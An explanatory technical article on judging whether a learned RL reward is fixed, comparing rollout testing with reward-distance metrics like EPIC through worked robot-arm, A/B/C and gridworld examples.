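# Reward-distance metrics and rollout testing: two ways to judge whether a learned reward is fixed

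## What it means for a learned reward to be fixed, and two ways to check

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a function that scores each step the agent takes. For many real tasks, nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so reward learning fits one to human data: demonstrations, choices between two pieces of behaviour, or corrections, in which a person interrupts a robot and redirects it. The resulting *learned reward* stands in for the *intended reward*, which would express what the person wants but usually isn't written down.

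Suppose a teacher watches a robot arm carry a cup over an open laptop, takes hold of the arm and drags it to one side. The robot refits its reward, and when the teacher runs the same task again, the arm goes around the laptop. The error is gone in that case, but the reward could still be wrong elsewhere, because the teacher has watched only one path across one table and the reward also scores every step the robot did not take.

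Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, start from almost this situation. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and a learner can attribute the correction to any of these. In one test, a cup that the arm didn't need to avoid stood next to the laptop. When the models learned only from corrections of the arm, they all penalised the area around the spot where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. A robot with such a reward would probably pass the teacher's repeat run but keep avoiding the original spot after somebody moved the laptop. One model came close to the true cost when the researchers kept the arm's motion constant and moved the laptop instead. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so the result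 shows that the data are ambiguous but not how ordinary users would correct the robot.

The learner can also pick the right object for the wrong reason. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning "no liquids near things that water damages", while the robot learns "avoid laptops". *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that people overlook some features of a task while demonstrating it, so the data cannot show how much those features matter. Wang (2026) notes in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a correction shows only how someone would change the robot's behaviour from one particular state. The *remaining divergence* is any difference between the learned and intended reward that persists after the correction and could change behaviour in some environment.

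### States, policies and regret

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, such as where the arm, the cup and the laptop are. The agent takes an *action* a, and a next state s′ follows. These three form a *transition*, (s, a, s′). The *dynamics* T give the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state, so T includes the effects of walls, physics and chance. An environment here is the dynamics plus a rule for where the agent starts.

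A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A reward R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every transition. The *return* G of a run is the sum of these numbers, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Runs of the same policy can differ by chance, so the return of a policy, G_R(π), is an average over runs.

Write R for the intended reward, R̂ for the learned one, and π_R and π_R̂ for the best policies under each. The *regret* is the return lost, by the standard of the intended reward, through following the learned one:

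Reg = G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂)

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) base a model of correction on this quantity in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent performs a series of tasks for a human, who gives a demonstration only when the loss exceeds a threshold ε. If the human does not intervene, the agent knows that its regret in that task was small, but it cannot conclude that its reward is right, because infinitely many rewards produce exactly the same behaviour in a single task.

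The smallest example comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, the paper that introduced the EPIC distance between rewards. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to put C above B. These numbers fit the two orders:

| Reward for reaching | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
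| Learned reward R̂ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, which is what the user wants, and the regret is 2 − 2 = 0. If a wall blocks A, the best remaining state for the user is B, but the agent goes to C, and the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. The learned reward is the same in both cases. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in an earlier version of their paper, in which the user likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. The robot buys apricots until there is a shortage, then buys durians.

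### Rollout testing

People usually judge a learned reward by looking at rollouts, which are runs of a policy in an environment. This *rollout testing* has two forms that people often treat as one.

One form of rollout testing runs the robot's existing policy in the test environments and observes its behaviour. The other freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from a random start, and observes that policy instead. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call the existing policy the "sampler", since its runs supplied the behaviour that people compared during reward learning, and the new one the "relearner". They argue that good behaviour by the sampler does not guarantee a sound reward, because the sampler trained alongside the reward and a new policy may do badly on the same reward. If passable behaviour in the training environment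 is enough, they argue, one can keep the sampler and discard the reward, but then the procedure has really learned a policy. A reward is worth having when somebody wants to train on it again, with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

The distinction also matters for the corrected robot. If its policy is a neural network trained while A was open, its behaviour in front of the wall depends partly on how that network generalises, so watching it gives only limited evidence about R̂. A robot that plans afresh from its learned reward in each new environment is closer to the retraining form.

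Gleave and colleagues note that rollout testing can reject a good reward or accept a bad one. A false negative occurs when the learned reward matches what the user wants but training fails to find a good policy for it, so the tester blames the reward for the clumsy behaviour. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) similarly object that rollout scores depend on the training algorithm and on chance in the environment as well as on the reward.

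The worse error for safety is a false positive, where the reward is bad but the test never exposes it. A tester could run the A/B/C agent ten thousand times with A open and see only correct choices. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a less artificial case. The learned reward differed clearly from the true one and was far off on some transitions, but policies trained on the two rewards earned almost identical returns in both test environments. The researchers then described a new environment containing an object that destroys the goal. The learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the true return would be zero.

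Retraining also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for each reward under test, and often for each environment. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) list humanoid robots and heavy physics simulators among the settings where rollouts are expensive or risky.

### Comparing the rewards themselves

The alternative is to measure how far apart R̂ and R are as functions, without using any policies. The obvious measure is the average absolute difference between them, but it penalizes harmless changes of scale. In the A/B/C example, the differences are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. Tripling the intended reward to 6, 3 and 0 triples every return, so the agent's choices stay the same. Yet the tripled reward differs from the original by 4, 2 and 0, an average of 2, which is three times the average for the fault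 that sends the agent to C.

Scale is the easy part of the problem. A less obvious kind of harmless change is *potential shaping*, which adds to the reward of each transition the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Researchers first used such bonuses as hints to speed up learning, and careless hints can ruin a task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, works through a bicycle that moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100, at a cost of 1 per step and with no discount. Add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction and a forward step earns 2 while a step back still costs 1. Going forward and back earns 1 each time round, for ever, and the goal loses its appeal. This has happened in practice: Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 with a reward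 for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, got one that went in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

We can fix the hint by using a potential, Φ, that rises by 3 from each state to the next. A forward step still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

The general reason is that the added terms cancel, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) briefly shows. Along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), whose −γΦ(s₁) term cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, and Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, whatever the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability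 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that this preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the theorem and also its converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can make the agent's best policy worse. The guarantee is for a potential that stays the same throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) is largely about what happens to the guarantee when the hints change during training.

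Two rewards are *equivalent* when scaling and shaping together turn one into the other, that is, when for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in all states. The learned reward in the A/B/C example is not equivalent to the intended one, because equivalent rewards always have the same best choices, and these two have different best choices in front of the wall.

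A useful distance should be zero between equivalent rewards, even if they are not identical. A *pseudometric* allows this, whereas a metric is zero only between identical objects. Like a metric, a pseudometric is zero from any object to itself, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the total distance through a third object. EPIC is a pseudometric that puts both rewards into a standard form and then measures how well they correlate.

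A distance metric needs a second reward to compare with the learned one, however. In a benchmark, the experimenter has a written-out *reference reward* for this. Where consulting the true reward is expensive, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in once, from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality guarantees that any learned reward is at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in. The teacher with the robot arm has neither a reference reward nor a stand-in.

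### Three strengths of "fixed"

So far "fixed" has covered at least three different claims about a learned reward.

- *Fixed in the tested cases*: in the runs that somebody inspected, the robot now behaves as the intended reward requires.
- *Fixed in one environment*: given that environment's dynamics and starting states, the learned and intended rewards have the same best policies, including in situations nobody happened to watch.
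- *Fixed in every environment*: the best policies agree whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts.

With A open, the A/B/C agent's reward is fixed in the tested cases and in that one environment, but not in every environment. The teacher's repeat run with the laptop supports only the claim about the tested cases. Retraining supports the claim about one environment, provided training succeeds and the test runs reach the states that matter.

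*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learned reward can differ from the intended one far more if it only has to be right in one environment than if it has to be right in all of them. Within one environment, the reward for a transition that cannot occur there can take any value. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can also change, as long as their probability-weighted average stays the same. Suppose the agent can reach B and C only through an action that leads to each with equal chance. The intended reward is 1 for B and 0 for C, and the learned reward is 0 for B and 1 for C. Both value the action at 0.5, so no amount of rollout testing in this environment will distinguish them. If the chance of reaching B rises to 90%, the intended value becomes 0.9 and the learned value 0.1.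 An agent following the learned reward will then wrongly take a sure 0.5 instead, if one is available.

Their general theorem is stronger than the example. It covers actions whose dynamics differ between the training environment and a new one. For any expected values chosen for these actions in the new environment, there is a reward that produces them and still gives every action the same expected value as the true reward in training. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state s′, as they do here.

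Direct comparison aims at the strongest claim, since equivalence is defined without reference to dynamics. In practice it also relies on a sample, but of transitions instead of runs. In an earlier version of their paper, Gleave and colleagues concede that any black-box test, including theirs, has predictive power only for the transitions it visits.

Even a reward that counts as fixed in every environment does so only if the agent optimises that reward alone. In Amin and colleagues' model, the agent adds a learned reward for the human's general preferences, such as careful driving, to a separate reward for the current task, such as parking. Scaling the learned reward can then change the agent's behaviour, because doubling it makes it outweigh the parking reward in some cases where it previously did not. Their rewards depend on a single state, which rules out all shaping except a constant shift.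 They show that two such rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

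## Testing in sampled environments: how many runs a rare fault takes

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its learned reward. A robot may add a reward for the current task, plan badly or misjudge where the laptop is. Rollout testing covers all of this because it runs the whole system that people will use. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute tested robot policies in simulation. On the task of turning a cup upside down, one policy stayed in its starting pose until time ran out in 89 of 200 runs. Comparing rewards could not have found this fault, because the policy had learned by imitating people and had no reward function.

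Rollout testing also doesn't require anyone to write out the intended reward. The teacher with the robot arm probably can't say how much longer the arm's path should be to keep the cup away from the laptop, but can see when the cup passes over the keyboard and correct the arm immediately. The distance between two reward functions is a single number, so a teacher who learned that it was too large still wouldn't know what the robot would do wrong.

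If the test environments are a fair sample of those the robot will meet, clean runs also put an upper bound on its failure rate, whatever form its reward takes. Testing for a rare fault this way takes many runs.

### The arithmetic of clean runs

Suppose a tester draws environments at random, and a fault shows in a fraction p of them. "Shows" means that the robot misbehaves and the tester notices. One run misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

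P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05 or below. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Fault shows in | Chance that 20 runs find it | Chance that 50 runs find it | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of environments | 88% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 2,995 |

If a wall blocks A in one environment out of a hundred, a tester who watches the A/B/C agent 50 times will more likely than not see only correct choices.

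The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"), because at any higher rate a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact bounds as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. A teacher who has watched the arm succeed on 20 different tables therefore can't rule out that it fails on one table in eight.

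*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying reinforcement learning policies, applies the formula at 90% confidence and finds that about 45 clean episodes certify a failure rate below 5%. If one episode fails, the exact binomial calculation raises the requirement to 77. For very rare and very serious failures, the number of runs needed becomes impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles.

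All of this assumes that runs are independent, but in robot tests they often aren't. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, robots do jobs in sequence without a reset, so each job starts from the state the last one left. Counting jobs as separate trials would therefore understate the uncertainty. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of rollouts. By the same reasoning, 300 runs past one laptop on one table count as only one sample when testing for a fault that depends on the layout.

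A correction also resets the count of runs, because the earlier runs tested a different reward. The environment that prompted the correction is no longer a random draw, since the teacher has just fitted the reward to it.

### When deployment differs from the test

In both formulas, p depends on the test distribution. If the tester never blocks A, p is zero, no matter how often the agent meets the wall in use. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, to hide its fault from test runs.

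The bound can be adjusted for a mild mismatch between the test and deployment. If no environment is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the rate in the test. With 300 clean runs and k = 5, the bound is 5% instead of 1%. But if the robot will meet environments that could not have appeared in the test, no such k exists, and clean runs alone give no bound.

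The TRI results show how much the choice of test conditions matters. The TRI LBM Team compared policies that had first trained on many tasks with policies trained from scratch on one. The pretrained policies did significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary simulated conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team altered the conditions. However, the team did not see the robot freeze in the cup task under the altered conditions, so a tester who used only those would have missed that fault.

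### How many trials robots get

Few robotics laboratories run close to 299 trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers usually run 20 to 30 real-world trials when comparing policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, give a range of 10 to 60. The numbers are small because somebody has to reset the scene after each trial and large policies run slowly.

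The TRI study was unusually large, with 1,800 real-robot trials. For each combination of task, policy and condition, the team ran 50 trials on hardware and normally 200 in simulation. The hardware trials were blind and run in random order. Even so, the team tested only one trained copy of each policy, so the error bars leave out variation between training runs.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticizes a 2024 best-practice guide by Kress-Gazit and colleagues for setting no minimum number of trials. In the guide's own worked example, which has 20 trials per policy and an 18-point gap in success rate, there is still more than a one in ten chance that the policy that scored lower is actually better. The survey estimates that measuring a single success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real rollouts.

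Recent work tries to reduce the number of trials by letting the evaluator stop early. With an ordinary significance test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces false verdicts more often than the stated 5%, and so does adding trials to an inconclusive batch. In STEP, a test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the evaluator sets an error rate and a maximum number of trials beforehand. The test then computes, for every possible tally of successes, whether to stop or continue, so that the total chance of a false verdict stays within the set error rate.

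On a towel-folding task, one policy had succeeded in 56% of 50 real trials and another in 92%. STEP would have told them apart after 19 to 23 trials each, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Policies with closer success rates were much harder to separate. Two publicly available policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP's result was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true rates, separating the policies confidently would require allowing for about 500 trials.

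A follow-up by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, uses partial credit, so that a robot that completes most of a task scores more than one that never moves. The evaluator keeps a running number X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, X changes to

X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better, with a 5% risk of error. Applied to data from the TRI study, the method needed 286 hardware runs out of 500 and 598 simulated runs out of 2,000. Like STEP, it relies on independent trials from an unchanging distribution.

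These tests are good at showing which policy does better on average, but comparing averages is a poor way to find a rare fault. *Physical AI* calculates that separating success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. The same calculation for 90% and 89% gives nearly 15,000. Watching for the fault itself takes far fewer runs. If one environment in a hundred makes the robot carry a cup over a laptop, a tester who would recognise that fault on sight needs only 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This advantage disappears if the fault looks like ordinary clumsiness.

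### Searching for failures

With random sampling, most runs take place in environments where nothing goes wrong. Testers can instead choose the environments. *ROBOGATE* (2026), for example, concentrates its tests near the boundary where a robot policy succeeds half the time. The idea is older, and Uesato and colleagues' 2018 experiments at DeepMind still show clearly how much it can help.

The researchers tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid upright, and counted a collision with a wall or a fall as a failure. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn what its failures had in common. But weaker versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training. The researchers used the existing records of that training to train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.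 To find a failure of the final agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

| Median over five agents | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, guided | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a fall, more than the agent had used in training.

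Uesato and colleagues also reran the final agent from the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. In the median humanoid case, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. One humanoid agent, however, had learned to handle all of those starting conditions but still failed from others.

Because the search deliberately favours dangerous environments, it finds failures more often than random sampling would. To recover the true failure rate, the tester divides each failure by how much the search over-represents its environment. Suppose one environment in a thousand triggers a fault, and the search picks such environments half the time. Each failure then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Half the runs fail, so the average over all runs is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, the true rate. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability,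 took 750 driving episodes with this method and 11,000 with random sampling. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random sampling.

The researchers acknowledge that the method fails if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This is a serious concern when the reward is wrong, because an agent early in training mostly fails from lack of skill, and a fault in the reward may appear only once the agent has become good at getting high reward. The predictor also needs a failure that a program can recognise, which is easy to define for a fall but often hard for an unwanted trade-off between two goods.

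### Choosing the environment that tells most about the reward

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for environments without needing a definition of failure. A designer writes a reward that works in the environments seen so far. The robot treats this reward as evidence about the true reward and proposes the next environment for the designer to examine. The designer then revises the reward, and the process repeats.

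The robot keeps a set of candidate weights w for the true reward. It assumes that a designer who looks at environment M is likely to write a reward w̃ that leads to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · G_w(ξ_w̃))

Here ξ_w̃ is the best run in M under w̃, G_w is that run's return under w, and β measures how careful the designer is. So a reward that works in M is strong evidence about behaviour in M but weak evidence about anything else. The robot then calculates, for each candidate environment, how much a new reward from the designer is expected to narrow down w, and proposes the environment where this expected narrowing is largest.

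In the A/B/C example, suppose the robot knows that A is best but considers "B above C" and "C above B" equally likely. With A open, the robot goes to A under either ordering, so a careful designer's answer gives no information about B and C, but with A blocked, the two orderings lead to different places and the answer gives one bit. The method would therefore propose the wall, even though nobody had specified that going to C is a failure.

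He and Dragan tested this on a simplified motorway, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and closeness to other cars. There were 274,000 possible development environments. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret in separate deployment environments than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones (p < 0.05 for both). In a study with 14 robotics experts, it also led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules, such as collisions and leaving the road.

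Some of the most useful proposals broke none of those rules. In several, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. The experts rated this as bad driving, but counting collisions would not have caught it. The most crowded environments, by contrast, often repeated difficulties the designer had already dealt with.

Each proposal took about four minutes of computing on one cloud machine, because the robot had to plan for 500 candidate rewards in each of 64 environments. That was feasible because the car's dynamics were known and planning was fast. He and Dragan call the computation intractable if each plan is replaced by a full reinforcement learning run. The method is also not guaranteed to find every edge case, since it searches only environments the simulator can produce and considers only rewards that its features can express.

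### Certifying a reward with a few questions

The same restriction to known features makes an even shorter test possible. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a "driver's test", a small set of questions that any robot can take and that only robots with suitable values pass. They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows. The return of a run ξ is then w · Φ(ξ), where w lists the weights and Φ(ξ) the discounted feature totals. A robot prefers run X to run Y exactly when

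w · (Φ(X) − Φ(Y)) > 0

This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary through the origin, and the robot's answer shows which half contains its weights.

A two-feature example shows how this works. Let w₁ be the reward for each step the arm takes over bare table and w₂ the reward for each step over the laptop. The intended weights are w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −5, there is no discount, and the arm can take three routes.

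| Route | Table steps | Laptop steps | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 2 | −12 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Long way round | 12 | 0 | −12 |

The robot should prefer the detour to the straight route, which requires 6w₁ > 2w₁ + 2w₂, or w₂ < 2w₁. It should also prefer the detour to the long way round, which requires 6w₁ > 12w₁, or w₁ < 0. On a graph of w₁ against w₂, the weights that satisfy both conditions form a wedge, and any robot whose weights lie inside it takes the detour.

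A robot with weights (−1, −1.5) fails the first question because it scores the straight route at −5 and the detour at −6. One with weights (1, −5) avoids the laptop but gets positive reward for moving, so it fails the second. A robot with weights (−2, −10) correctly passes both, since its reward is just double the intended one. Further questions may be redundant. For example, a robot prefers the detour to a route with three steps of each kind only if w₂ < w₁, which already follows from the first two answers. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove redundant questions.

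The certificate covers only the environment the tester designed it for. Suppose a robot with weights (−1, −3) passes both questions, and a pile of books then lengthens the detour to 10 steps. The robot scores the detour at −10 and the straight route at −8, so it carries the cup over the laptop. The detour is still better under the intended weights, which score it at −10 and the straight route at −12. The tester could have caught this by adding a question that requires w₂ < 4w₁. For a known list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest taking the weights that satisfy the conditions for all of them.

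The tester doesn't need to know the intended weights. People can compare runs, and each answer gives a half-space for the test. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one test reached perfect accuracy with six questions selected from 100 answered comparisons. A pilot using the researchers' own preferences reached 72%. To decide which rewards were good, the researchers watched one optimal run for each and judged whether it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this could miss faults in states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches, which is also the weakness of rollout testing.

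Human comparisons can also make the test too strict. A robot may fail because it ranks two bad runs differently from the human, even though it would never choose either.

### How far the certificate reaches

A finite test of a robot's actions cannot give certainty unless we assume that the robot optimises some reward. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random. If it picks a good action with probability q each time, it passes n questions with probability qⁿ. This is the same formula as for missed faults, with q in place of 1 − p.

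With that assumption, a tester who completely controls the environments can do much better, even without linear features. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use two specially built environments to verify a reward on states, to within a chosen tolerance, for every environment with the same states. From each state other than the best and the worst, the robot can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

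In the A/B/C example, rescaling the intended rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first environment offers a robot in B a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The robot should stay, because B is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 0.4. The faulty agent values B at 0 and C at 0.5, so it values the gamble at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and leaves. The second environment raises the chance of A to 60%, which makes gambling the right choice. An agent that chooses correctly in both environments must value B between 0.4 and 0.6.

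Testing in two environments requires the tester to read the robot's choice in every state, not just run the robot twice. The tester must also be able to build such gambles and have the intended reward written out. None of these conditions holds for a robot arm on a real table.

Missing features are a more ordinary problem. The models that Ngui and colleagues trained on corrections of the arm penalised the place where the laptop had first stood. Suppose the example has a third feature, steps over that place, and a robot has weights of −1 for table steps, 0 for laptop steps and −5 for steps over the place. While the laptop stays put, the second and third features always have the same value, so this robot answers every question as a robot with the intended reward would. A tester who has left out the third feature will see a complete certificate for a robot that ignores laptops, but one who knows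 about it can add a question in which the laptop has moved.

Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complex as one likes, including the output of a neural network with one final layer of weights on top. They also point to methods that let a robot detect when its features don't explain a person's behavior and ask for new ones. Both help if the human's reward is at least roughly a weighted sum of the robot's final features.

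If the whole reward is a neural network and all its layers can change, the parameters that satisfy a preference for one run over another no longer form a half-space. More importantly, the answers no longer carry over to new cases. In the linear example, two weights determine the reward of every possible step, so a few answers about three routes also constrain all other routes. A flexible network can give the right answer about every run in the test and still assign almost any value to a step that none of those runs contains.

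## Two gridworld rewards with the same best behaviour: how EPIC tells them apart

Anyone who has both reward functions can compare them on any transition, including those that never occur in a test run. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes the potential shaping from each reward, then measures how well the results correlate.

Gleave and colleagues introduce EPIC with a gridworld, a three-by-three board on which an agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring square. Two of the rewards they define for it, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy, along the middle row, as long as every move goes where the agent intends. Now suppose the floor is slippery. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge and a penalty of 1 for walking along the top row instead. If the agent has a chance q of slipping over the edge somewhere along the middle row, its average penalty on that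 route is 4q. Ignoring slips elsewhere, the top row becomes the better choice under Cliff once q is above 1/4. The best policy under Path is then different from the one under Cliff.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a tester who runs both best policies on the firm floor sees the same path twice and could conclude that the rewards are equivalent. Two other rewards, Sparse and Dense, differ on every transition, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is only a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. The distance between Sparse and Cliff is 0.37.

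Gleave and colleagues calculated these distances by giving equal weight to every action in every square and assuming that the agent never slips. The step over the edge therefore counts in the comparison, although neither best policy takes it when there is no slipping.

### Removing the potential

EPIC first rewrites each reward in a *canonical form*, which uses averages over random transitions. Lowercase letters denote the transition being evaluated, and the capitals S, S′ and A denote random draws. S and S′ are states drawn independently from a distribution D_S, and A is an action drawn from a distribution D_A (not the state A of the earlier example). E is the average over these draws.

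Let m(s) = E[R(s, A, S′)] be the average reward for leaving state s, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states, E[R(S, A, S′)]. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The middle terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. So the canonical form is equivalent to the original reward and has the same best policies. Gleave and colleagues describe it in their slides as the shaped and shifted version of R in which the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

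Any shaping already in the reward cancels. Suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let Φ̄ be the average of Φ over states. This changes each term of the canonical form as follows.

| Term | Change due to the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

The second row cancels the γΦ(s′) in the first, the third cancels the −Φ(s), and the last cancels the leftover constants. The last row works only because S and S′ come from the same distribution, so Φ has the same average over both.

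In the A/B/C example, the intended reward is 2 for reaching A, 1 for B and 0 for C, wherever the agent comes from. Suppose these are the only states, γ is 0.9, and we add a potential of 10 at C and 0 elsewhere. Entering C then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10.

| Shaped reward | To A | To B | To C | Average for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
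| From B | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| From C | −8 | −9 | −1 | −6 |

The canonical form of this reward favours moves to A, although the raw entries appear to favour C. The average over all nine entries is 2/3, so with uniform states the canonical reward for going from A to C is 9 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 2/3 = −1. For going from C to A it is −8 + 0.9 × 4 + 6 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The same calculation for the other entries gives 1 for every move to A, 0 for every move to B and −1 for every move to C. The unshaped reward has the same canonical form, because its average reward for leaving any state is 1, so the formula just subtracts 1 from its values of 2, 1 and 0.

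The formula does not use the transition dynamics. S′ is a random state, whether or not the agent could reach it in one step, so the calculation includes moves such as jumping across the board. Gleave and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data.

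Such an error does not stay where it is. If R is wrong by λ on one transition, from state x through action u to state x′, the shaping that canonicalisation adds to other transitions shifts by up to

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x′)

where D_S(x) is the probability of drawing x, and so on. With three equally likely states, three equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, that is λ × 1.3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.14λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend spreading D_S and D_A widely, so that no single transition carries much weight.

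### Correlating the canonical rewards

The canonical forms still differ when one reward is a multiple of the other. EPIC deals with this by taking the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution D, which says how much each transition counts, and converting it into a distance:

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

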